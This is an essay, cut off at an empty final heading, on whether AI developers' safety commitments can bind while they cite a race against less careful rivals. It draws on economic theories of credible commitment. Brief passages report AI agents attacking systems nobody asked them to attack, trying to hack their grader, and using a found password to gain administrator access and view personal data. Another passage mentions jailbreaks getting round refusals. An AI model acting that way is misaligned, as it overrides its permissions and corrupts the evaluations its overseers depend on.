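# Can an AI developer's safety commitments bind while it says it is racing a less careful rival?

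## What do AI developers promise about safety, and when does a promise bind?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all make money from their models. Each has published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. These frameworks set out when the company would keep a model from customers or pause work on it.

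An AI company might promise in advance to withhold its best product partly because nobody can say with confidence what the next model will be able to do, and the safeguards for a dangerous one can take a long time to build. A company that waits for the danger to appear will have to decide when the model is already trained and customers are waiting. Anthropic (2026), looking back on its own framework, wrote that it had hoped to make safeguards an internal requirement for launching a model, and to encourage rivals to publish something similar. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who worked on the idea from the start and later joined Anthropic, describes a more modest mechanism in which companies work to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they have announced.

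Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came first, taking effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). It tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed on 18 December 2023 (AGORA policy database, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). It limits what OpenAI may release or develop further according to how much risk a model poses. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, names "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks and lists safeguards that the company might apply at those levels.

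All three rest on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer will put stated safeguards in place before going further, or stop work. Karnofsky's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains how they work. By the time it appeared, sixteen companies had said in a joint statement at a summit in Seoul that they would write frameworks along these lines. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set beforehand.

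### One promise, step by step

Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still would also want to. But an expert might be able to coach a beginner remotely by trading photographs and video and answering questions. If an AI model could do the same, anyone with access to the model would have that expert help.

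Developers already train their models to refuse such requests, but the refusals are unreliable. Users find patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to cooperate anyway. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can also train the refusals out of it.

The "if" half of the promise is a tripwire capability. In the primer, it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky's rough definition assumes that the person has a college education but no deep relevant expertise and can spend perhaps $50,000 and six months, and it sets the chance of success above, say, 10 percent.

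Under the "then" half, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot meet both conditions, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

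A conclusive test of whether a model had reached the tripwire would give one group of novices the model and another group only search engines and textbooks, then count how many in each produced a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can substitute a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory problems, or have a human expert play the part of the model over a chat channel to learn which steps beginners fail at. Mostly they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those probably can't substitute for an expert, but one that does well may still be useless for laboratory work, which is why the primer suggests triggering the safeguards early, with a margin.

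The margin has mattered a good deal. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Anthropic had switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. So an if-then commitment is less automatic than its name suggests, because somebody at the company has to judge whether the condition has been met.

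A real framework can contain more than one such promise for the same danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biology. At the lower one, "High", a model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has adequate safeguards in place. At "Critical", a model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. This second promise is much harder to keep, because it stops the work that leads to all later products, while the first delays only a single product.

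### Four things called commitments

Readers and sometimes writers of these documents use "commitment" for at least four kinds of statement. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would break each one.

A promise binds most clearly when it is a rule. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic had gone ahead without those safeguards, anyone who knew the facts could have said that it had broken its word. People might have disagreed about what "acceptable" meant, but they would still have been arguing about whether Anthropic had broken its commitment.

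A public goal is a target that a developer announces and invites people to grade it on. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety projects, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the roadmap's goals "are not hard commitments". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) similarly describes safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about how risky a system is, as an "aspirational north star". A developer that misses a goal gets a bad grade and some criticism, but it has not done anything it said it would not do.

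Forecasts are easier to mistake for promises. In *Our principles*, OpenAI writes, "We expect there will be periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other organisations building advanced AI to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is literally a prediction, though it sounds like a promise to pause. If no such period arrives, OpenAI will only have predicted wrongly. OpenAI's statement in *AI policy window* that it will continue "slowing development when necessary" is harder to classify. It is worded as a promise, but OpenAI gives no test of necessity in that sentence, so an outsider could never show that the company had broken it. It is probably best read as a forecast too.

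The fourth kind, a recommendation, concerns what everyone ought to do. In the same piece, OpenAI calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and in November 2026 its leaders offered a starting point for them in *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic's current policy includes a column of recommendations for the industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. A developer can sincerely want a standard for everyone while declining to meet it alone.

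These kinds of statement often appear together. In the row of Anthropic's table on known chemical and biological weapons, the only rule is that the company will keep its present protections or better ones. The company also says there that it expects to meet a higher standard, and that any frontier developer should meet it.

Karnofsky argues that policies which look frustratingly vague from outside can greatly change how a company behaves, while a rigid commitment can tie it to measures that turn out to do little for safety. That may be right about how companies work, but vague policies still give outsiders less to hold a developer to and leave the developer more room to decide afterwards what it meant.

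### Kept, bound, believed

A promise is binding if it changes what the developer does when the developer would rather do otherwise. It is credible if people are right to believe it beforehand. A company might keep a promise it would rather break, even though nobody had good reason to expect the company to keep it. That promise restrained the company, but it was no use to a rival or government making plans. If people trust a promise that the company later breaks, the promise was never credible by this definition.

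Neither word means the same as "kept", and the difference is easy to miss because people usually look first at whether a developer has kept its promises. Suppose a man promises to give up drink if his doctor finds liver damage. He can drink every evening until the test results come back and still be keeping his promise.

OpenAI's promise to stop was in that position for some time. Its first Preparedness Framework ruled out further development of a model whose risk stayed at "critical" after safeguards. Sixteen months later, in April 2025, OpenAI reported that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. The company had kept its promise, but because the condition had not arisen, its conduct up to then is almost no evidence of what it would do if it did.

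The condition arose in cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains this promise.

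A developer can also keep a promise without being bound by it if it would have done the same thing anyway. Guarding model weights against theft protects both the public and a very expensive trade secret, so a developer that promises good security and delivers it may have given up nothing.

Some evidence suggests that a promise changed a developer's behaviour. Anthropic's rule on biological weapons required it to make jailbreaks much harder, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached its present standard without something very like that rule. The work involved many teams whose members had other priorities. Engineers had to build filters into the live product and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to deal with customers who wanted exemptions or whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Karnofsky is an insider who advised on that work, so his account deserves some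 discount, but it is detailed and includes a doubt about whether the result was worth the effort. It also concerns only the easier half of an if-then commitment, which is adding the safeguards. Anthropic managed to do so at what it called reasonable cost, so it never had to choose between stopping and breaking its word.

### The puzzle

How much a developer loses by stopping depends heavily on how close its rivals are. Suppose a developer finds that its new model has crossed a threshold and that the safeguards will take six months. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the developer can wait and still be well ahead, and it might have waited without any promise. If the rival is two months behind, waiting six months means losing the lead, along with whatever customers, investment and influence go with it. In that case, a promise to stop would have to outweigh the developer's incentive to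 continue.

The race argument is the claim that a careful developer should keep going because a less careful rival would otherwise lead. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its current policy, saying that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others pressed on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company wrote in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The worry is as old as the safety frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause, which would let a developer relax its promise if someone outside the commitments was close to building a more capable model.

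A promise to stop matters most when a rival is close, but that is also when the race argument gives a developer a reason not to stop.

Karnofsky regrets that people read Anthropic's original policy as the company "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up before they passed the Sirens because he knew he would want to go to them and would be wrong to want it. By contrast, a developer that accepts the race argument believes that when the time comes to stop, it may well be right to want to continue, and that continuing may even be safer for everyone. Its rivals, regulators and staff can all hear it say so, and then have to decide how far to trust its promise to stop.

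## What makes a costly promise credible?

Economists have studied what makes costly promises credible since at least the 1950s. Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that a bargainer can do better by giving up some of his own options.

In Schelling's example, a buyer gains by making one of his own choices worse. The man wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him, but the seller knows he would go higher and has little reason to believe his refusals. Suppose the man makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

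The bet has a weakness, because the seller can seek out the third party and offer a small sum to release the buyer from it. A promise's credibility therefore depends a good deal on who can release the promiser and whether anyone can reach that person.

Schelling also writes about threats, which don't have to be carried out if they work. But if a developer promises to stop work on a dangerous model and the danger appears, it can keep its word only by stopping and accepting all the resulting losses.

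A binding promise can benefit whoever makes it. Schelling gives the example of a company's legal privilege of being sued. Nobody wants a lawsuit, but a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. An AI developer might likewise gain from a believable promise to stop. Cautious researchers might join it, governments might leave it alone, and rivals might feel less need to hurry. The developer would get most of these benefits before it had to stop anything.

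### Best when made, worse when due

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed why that timing is a problem even for an honest promiser. In their example, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood protection there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere, and the government would get what it wanted without spending anything. But once houses are standing on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them. People can work this out in advance, so they build there, and army engineers eventually put up dams and levees.

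Patents have the same structure. The promise of a monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, everyone else would be better off if anybody could copy it. Governments honour patents anyway because they judge the rule by its effect on inventors, including future ones.

In the two-period version of the argument, people make a choice *x*₁ based on what they expect a later policy *π*₂ to be. A planner who waits until the second period to choose *π*₂ takes *x*₁ as given, since it has already happened. The best plan made in advance would also account for how the expected *π*₂ affects *x*₁. The two policies are the same only if expectations about *π*₂ do not affect *x*₁, or if *x*₁ does not affect the result.

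For an AI developer, *x*₁ is whatever staff, regulators and rivals did while they still expected it to stop. By the time the developer has to decide whether to stop, those actions are in the past, so a developer that considers only what would be best from now on will ignore them. People who expect it to reason this way won't rely on the promise in the first place.

A developer could be sincere, well run and concerned for the public, and its promise to stop might still have little credibility. Kydland and Prescott wrote that there are reasons to deny policymakers discretion other than their being "stupid or evil". A later review, *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years*, called it astonishing that everyone in these examples seems to want the same thing, but added that this is partly an illusion because each private person is pursuing their own interests.

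A developer may also drop a plan for an innocent reason, because it has learned something new. Kydland and Prescott set this case aside by letting a plan specify what to do in each circumstance that might arise. They call a plan inconsistent if the planner wants to depart from it even though nothing unforeseen has happened. A developer that abandons a safeguard because it turned out to be useless is therefore doing something different from one that abandons it to avoid a sacrifice it had foreseen. Outsiders will often struggle to tell which has happened, and the developer may too.

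Most promisers are only partly reliable. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best plan it can, is tempted to break it, and does so with a fixed probability that the public knows. People dealing with an AI developer are in a similar position, but they don't know the probability.

### What can outsiders learn from what a developer does?

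One way to estimate how likely a developer is to keep a costly promise is to look for evidence of what kind of developer it is. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) provides the standard theory, which concerns employers who cannot tell good job applicants from bad ones.

In Spence's simplest case, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers only *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y*\* raises a worker's wage by 1. This is worthwhile for less productive workers only if *y*\* is below 1, but for more productive workers as long as *y*\* is below 2. If *y*\* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, so employers can identify them even if the education teaches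 nothing useful.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer that pauses work to show that it is careful. Suppose, for illustration, that a reputation for being careful is worth 20. A pause sets a careful developer back by 10, since it has safety work to do in the meantime, and sets a careless one back by 30. Overall, the careful developer gains 10 by pausing, while the careless one would lose 10. Only the careful one pauses, so people who see the pause can infer that the developer is careful.

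If the reputation is instead worth 40, perhaps because governments have started to buy only from developers they trust, the careful developer gains 30 by pausing and the careless one gains 10. Both pause, so observers can't use the pause to tell them apart, although refusing to pause might still show that a developer is careless. With these costs, pausing distinguishes the two only when the reputation is worth between 10 and 30. So a pause that was good evidence in one year could be poor evidence a few years later, when more money depends on being trusted.

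Patell and Guest (2026) raise a harder problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from being left alone until it is strong, so it will sacrifice at least as much to look harmless. In the example, trust might be worth 20 to the careful developer but 45 to a careless one that means to exploit it. The careless developer then comes out 15 ahead by pausing, even though it loses 30 from the pause, three times what the careful one loses. The objection applies less to developers than to states, because most of what developers gain from trust is ordinary business, but it does apply to a company that wants regulators to leave it alone until it is too far ahead for them to catch up.

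An AI developer gives up less by talking about safety than by pausing development, and outsiders hear far more talk than they see pauses. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what a listener can learn from statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker. They found that a speaker who knows more than the listener, and wants something slightly different, can convey only broad categories of information. The closer their interests are, the more the speaker can convey.

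Here is a version of their model with illustrative numbers. A new AI model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the developer knows the true figure. A regulator wants to set restrictions at the same level as the danger, but the developer always wants them 0.1 lower. The regulator can't believe an exact figure, because if it did, the developer would understate the danger. But the developer can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator then sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.85 for "above" and 0.35 for "below". At a danger of exactly 0.7, the developer would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Below that point it prefers the lighter restrictions and above it the heavier ones, so it has no reason to lie. If the developer wanted restrictions at least 0.25 lower, even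 this crude report wouldn't be credible, and the regulator would do as well to ignore it.

There is some reason to take a developer seriously when it volunteers that its model is dangerous, provided it doesn't also gain by seeming powerful. There is much less reason to believe a bare statement that it would stop if it had to, because careful and careless developers can both say that and both want people to believe it.

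### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly act can reveal what a developer is like without changing what it will do later. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, separated these two effects while studying how leaders convince other states that they are serious. A leader who sinks costs spends money now, for instance by mobilising troops. A leader who ties hands makes backing down more damaging later, usually through a public statement that would embarrass him at home if he went back on it. Political scientists call the harm from that embarrassment an audience cost. For a company, this would be the trust, staff or customers it lost by publicly breaking its word. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the distinction between commitment and signalling, which scholars had often muddled.

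Suppose a developer has promised to stop if its model proves dangerous, and the model does. As an illustration, say the developer would lose 50 by stopping. If it would lose 20 by breaking the promise, it loses less by carrying on, so the promise fails. If the penalty for breaking the promise is above 50, it loses less by stopping. At exactly 50 the losses are equal, and the promise holds if the developer has even a slight preference for keeping its word.

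Suppose also that the developer spent 30 last year on a safety laboratory. People may learn something about its priorities from that, but the money is gone whether or not the developer stops, so it still has to choose between losing 50 and losing 20. Outsiders can easily be misled, because an impressive laboratory is easier to notice than a missing penalty.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two types leave gaps. A cost can fall now or later, and it may or may not depend on what the signaller does, which makes four combinations. Instalment costs fall later, whatever the signaller does. For example, a country that builds a military base abroad to show that it will defend an ally has to keep paying for its upkeep. Reducible costs fall now, but the signaller gets some of the money back by doing what it said it would. Bomb shelters, for example, cost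 money today but make a war less costly if the government carries out its threat to fight.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these four categories to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. One of its three case studies is about how companies signal their intentions when they develop and release large language models.

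| Type of cost | When it falls | Does it depend on keeping the promise? | CSET's examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it falls only on a promiser that breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements |
| Instalment | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
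| Reducible | Now | Yes, keeping the promise recovers some of it | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well, but a sunk cost falls on the sender whether or not it backs down. The difference matters for a promise to stop, because only a loss that depends on what the developer does can change its decision. Some of the examples are also hard to assign to a single category. A testing facility, for instance, would be weak evidence of a developer's intentions if the developer built it mainly to improve its products.

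Quek tested how much people believe each type of signal in an online experiment with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a Country X that threatened war over a piece of territory, and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat from 0 to 6. The signal's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. With tied hands, the average rating was 4.45 when there was no penalty for backing down, 4.18 when the penalty was 2 and 4.91 when it was 10. Sunk costs showed a similar pattern, with a small cost no more convincing than none. Only with reducible costs did the rating rise at each step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

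This evidence is about which threats people find believable, so it can't show which promises AI developers would keep. The participants also knew that X could have chosen a much larger cost, and may have taken a cost of 2 as a sign that X was half-hearted. Still, a developer that attaches a token penalty to its promise may be no more convincing than one that attaches none.

The most extreme way of tying hands is to remove the option. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, and consider AI systems that would be unable or unwilling to help their owner attack another country. If such a guarantee worked, it would not matter how tempted the owner was. But developers do not know how to make a model refuse reliably, and outsiders would need to know that there was no secret system without the restriction.

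### Leaving a way out

A penalty large enough to hold a developer to its promise in every circumstance would also hold it there when it had good reason to break the promise. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argued that governments hold back from strong promises about their currencies because the penalty for breaking them is larger. A developer that can imagine good reasons to continue development may likewise promise very little.

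An escape clause can help make a costly promise credible without leaving everything to the promiser's discretion. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances and still constrain the policymaker, as long as it does so in advance. The promise's credibility depends on how easily the promiser can use the escape clause.

Monetary economists have studied a case in which a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Average inflation falls, but the banker responds too rigidly to economic shocks. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it uses it. In ordinary times the penalty deters dismissal, so the banker can stay strict. In an extreme shock, the government would accept the penalty to remove the banker, so the banker gives way.

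To extend the earlier example, suppose the developer would lose 100 by openly breaking its promise and 60 by using an escape clause. It will stop if it would lose 50 by stopping, but use the clause if it would lose 80. If it would lose only 5 by using the clause, it will use the clause in both cases and carry on with a dangerous model without breaking its promise.

The cost might be having to get an outside body's agreement, or extra safety spending that the developer would rather avoid. It works best with a trigger that other people can check, such as a rival's release of a more capable model. The trigger in Karnofsky's primer, that a rival is close to building such a model, would be much harder to check, and the main evidence might come from the developer asking to be released. Schelling warned that any loophole the other side can see weakens a threat from the start, and the same applies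 to these commitments.

### Four tests

Anyone deciding how far to rely on a developer's promise can ask whether outsiders can see a breach, who would punish it, how severe the punishment would be, and who may rewrite the promise.

Schelling insisted that people can stake their reputations only on things that others can observe. His example was the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Because the agency had not yet decided each country's baseline amount, nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had received a bonus or a cut, so the plan was not very convincing. Schelling recommended attaching consequences to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon, even when the real worry is its use. Outsiders can see an AI developer release a model, but they mostly can't see a halt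 in training, and a private judgement that safeguards are good enough is even harder to see. Poor visibility also raises the penalty that a promise needs. If outsiders catch only half of all breaches, a developer that would lose 50 by stopping needs to face a penalty of at least 100 if caught.

Somebody also has to want to impose that penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the breach seemed to help the United States. A developer's investors and customers might not punish a broken promise either if it brought them a better product, especially if they accepted that a rival had left the company no choice. There is some doubt about audience costs even among states, where the idea began. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs were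 crucial in any of them. A court can penalize a broken promise without public anger, but it usually needs someone with a right to sue, and that person may settle.

A penalty makes a promise credible only if it is large enough compared with what the developer would gain by carrying on. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift" problem, in which a sum that looks enormous today could look trivial to whoever controls very powerful AI. A fixed fine might therefore deter a developer from breaking its promise for a small gain but not for the largest one. Schelling suggested dividing large promises into smaller ones. Two people who each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does may both be tempted to cheat, but if they take turns giving small amounts, neither ever has much at risk. A developer could similarly promise a short delay for each missing safeguard instead of one complete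 stop at the end. Outsiders would learn early whether it kept its word, and it would have something to lose by breaking the next promise. This approach is less useful if the danger arrives all at once.

A penalty for breaking a promise is also of little use if the promiser can change the promise first. Schelling mentions a Yale rule that barred instructors from changing a recorded grade, which protected them from students who might have pressured them to do so. A developer that can revise its own safety framework has no such protection. Patell and Guest add that the people in charge may be replaced, or may come to want different things as they gain power, so the sincerity of those who wrote a promise is only a limited guide to whether it will be kept. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious, and suggested that a change in economic policy might take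 effect only two years after Congress had passed it. They would have made the rules slow to change except in emergencies, which leaves open who decides what counts as an emergency.

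## Is it right to keep going because a less careful rival will?

A penalty that stops a developer from breaking its commitments is useful only if the developer ought to keep them, and a developer that accepts the race argument thinks it sometimes shouldn't.

Developers usually give the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever the careful developer does.
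2. If the careful developer does not lead, a less careful one probably will.
3. A careful developer at the frontier can lower the total risk from AI, including the risk from other developers' models.
4. A developer that stops alone gives up that ability.
5. So a careful developer that stops alone makes the world less safe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that by building AI carefully, the company could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist.

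Even if continuing is safer than leaving the field to a less careful rival, a developer that concludes it should continue is also assuming that only the total danger matters, and not who causes it. People don't usually excuse an arms dealer because somebody else would have sold the guns. They might excuse one who sold fewer guns than the competition and persuaded the competition to check its customers, which is closer to how AI developers describe themselves. Even so, a developer that continues exposes people to a danger it creates, and nobody has asked them whether they accept that in exchange for a lower total danger.

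### Which rival?

Sometimes the rival is another company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports.

At other times the rival is an authoritarian state, which in practice mostly means China. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He explained why at more length in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, writing that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that powerful AI could make repression permanent. Safe and obedient AI would make a government better equipped to repress people, so the rival's carelessness isn't the main worry here.

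The threat from China is a reason for American developers not to all stop together, but it gives any one of them much less reason to keep going, unless the country's lead depends heavily on that company. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, the new leader would most likely be another American developer, and the United States would still be ahead of China.

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". By this he means proving that a company can behave responsibly and letting market forces push other companies to copy it, not hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and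 the media sometimes have a similar effect.

A developer in this kind of race needs only to do well enough that others want to copy it, even if it doesn't win. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Pausing might even help, since a developer that paused and survived would show others that they could too. But a company that stopped for good would have few recruits or customers through whom to pressure others.

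### Would someone build it anyway?

Many people want to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and lists some of those who have urged one. An official US commission advised Congress in 2024 to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and the US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. No single company could end this push by leaving the field.

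But a developer that reasons this way treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed, even though they are watching what it does. If they all continue because each expects the others to, all of their expectations will be correct. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the language of an AI race could itself encourage people to cut corners on safety, whether or not anyone was really racing.

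American politics has since given some support to that warning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican saying that the country is "in an arms race with China", and describes a feeling in both parties that any regulation must not hamper American companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

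There is real doubt about whether China was racing at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the story of a US-China contest for dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remained one. On that view, almost all those promoting the story were Western, many stood to benefit from it, and the companies actually racing to AGI were mostly American and racing each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the race story takes hold.

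*Against racing to AGI* went further in July 2025 and doubted that anyone was in a race to AGI yet. That doubt now looks out of date for the American companies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are increasingly able to help build their successors.

The claim that someone will build powerful AI anyway is therefore a good prediction of what would happen if one developer stopped and nobody else changed course, but it doesn't show that nobody else could. In June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation with the power to slow frontier development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. By September the heads of rival companies were calling for restraint, although Connor Martin thought,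 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Amodei also wants AI companies to slow down together, but he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### How close is the rival, and how careless?

Among American companies, the rival is certainly close. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a long reading of the prospectus Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public, he cites, among other reasons, a run of Anthropic models that people disliked and an impressive one from OpenAI.

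China seems to be further behind. Amodei credits American export controls on chips with much of the American lead. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also argues that the lead is large enough for American companies to take reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees. If they are right, fear of China is a poor reason to skip a safeguard, though it may still be a good reason not to stop for years. Chinese developers may also face restraints. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a *Nature* article from December 2025 about China's plan to lead the world on AI regulation.

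It is harder to judge how careless a rival is. Anthropic could point to the 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. But Amodei says it would be a mistake to treat this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to the company's prospectus, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to take administrator access, then looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The two companies may well differ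 in how careful they are, but these incidents don't show by how much.

Several developers also think of themselves as the careful one. In one week of June 2026, The Next Web noted, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both published warnings and asked for stronger public oversight, while their companies kept releasing bigger models. Altman and Amodei have both argued that democracies must develop AGI before authoritarian states do. If each company believes the other is more reckless, each will keep going for the sake of safety, and at least one will be wrong. Since a developer can't settle the matter by examining its own intentions, it would need outsiders to compare its practices with its rivals', and it would have to accept the result if it came second.

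### What a place at the frontier is worth

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, identifies three factors that make AI development safer. "Safety progress" is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, "risk evaluation" is the ability to track how dangerous a given development would be, and "capability restraint" is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

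A developer at the frontier is well placed to help improve safety and evaluate risks, because it can study the strongest models directly. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares studying their alignment, or whether they could be trusted to do what people wanted, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from current models. He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others have built carelessly.

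A developer that stops, however, still has its latest model, which is presumably the one that most needs study. Its researchers could keep experimenting on that model while the developer held off training a successor. Their findings would become less useful as rivals built different and more capable systems, but that would take time, and a halt of a few months might set their research back very little.

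The evidence that a careful developer improves its rivals is suggestive. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within about a year of Anthropic's. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and a White House accord has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But the other companies and the government may have had their own reasons. Amodei's account of recruitment is more direct evidence because it describes how the influence works, but he has the most interest in its being true. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism and expects its effects to be good on the whole, but he worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits.

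Mowshowitz's more serious objection starts from Amodei's admission that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is inducing other companies both to adopt better practices and to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks this is a bad deal because even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate for superintelligence, and especially because a company can race to the top from second place.

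Anthropic could reply that OpenAI and Google have plenty of reasons to hurry even without it, and that a company in second place has less influence. These are fair points about how much Anthropic speeds up the race and how much influence it would lose by falling behind, but Amodei's essay gives no figure for either.

### What stopping alone would cost

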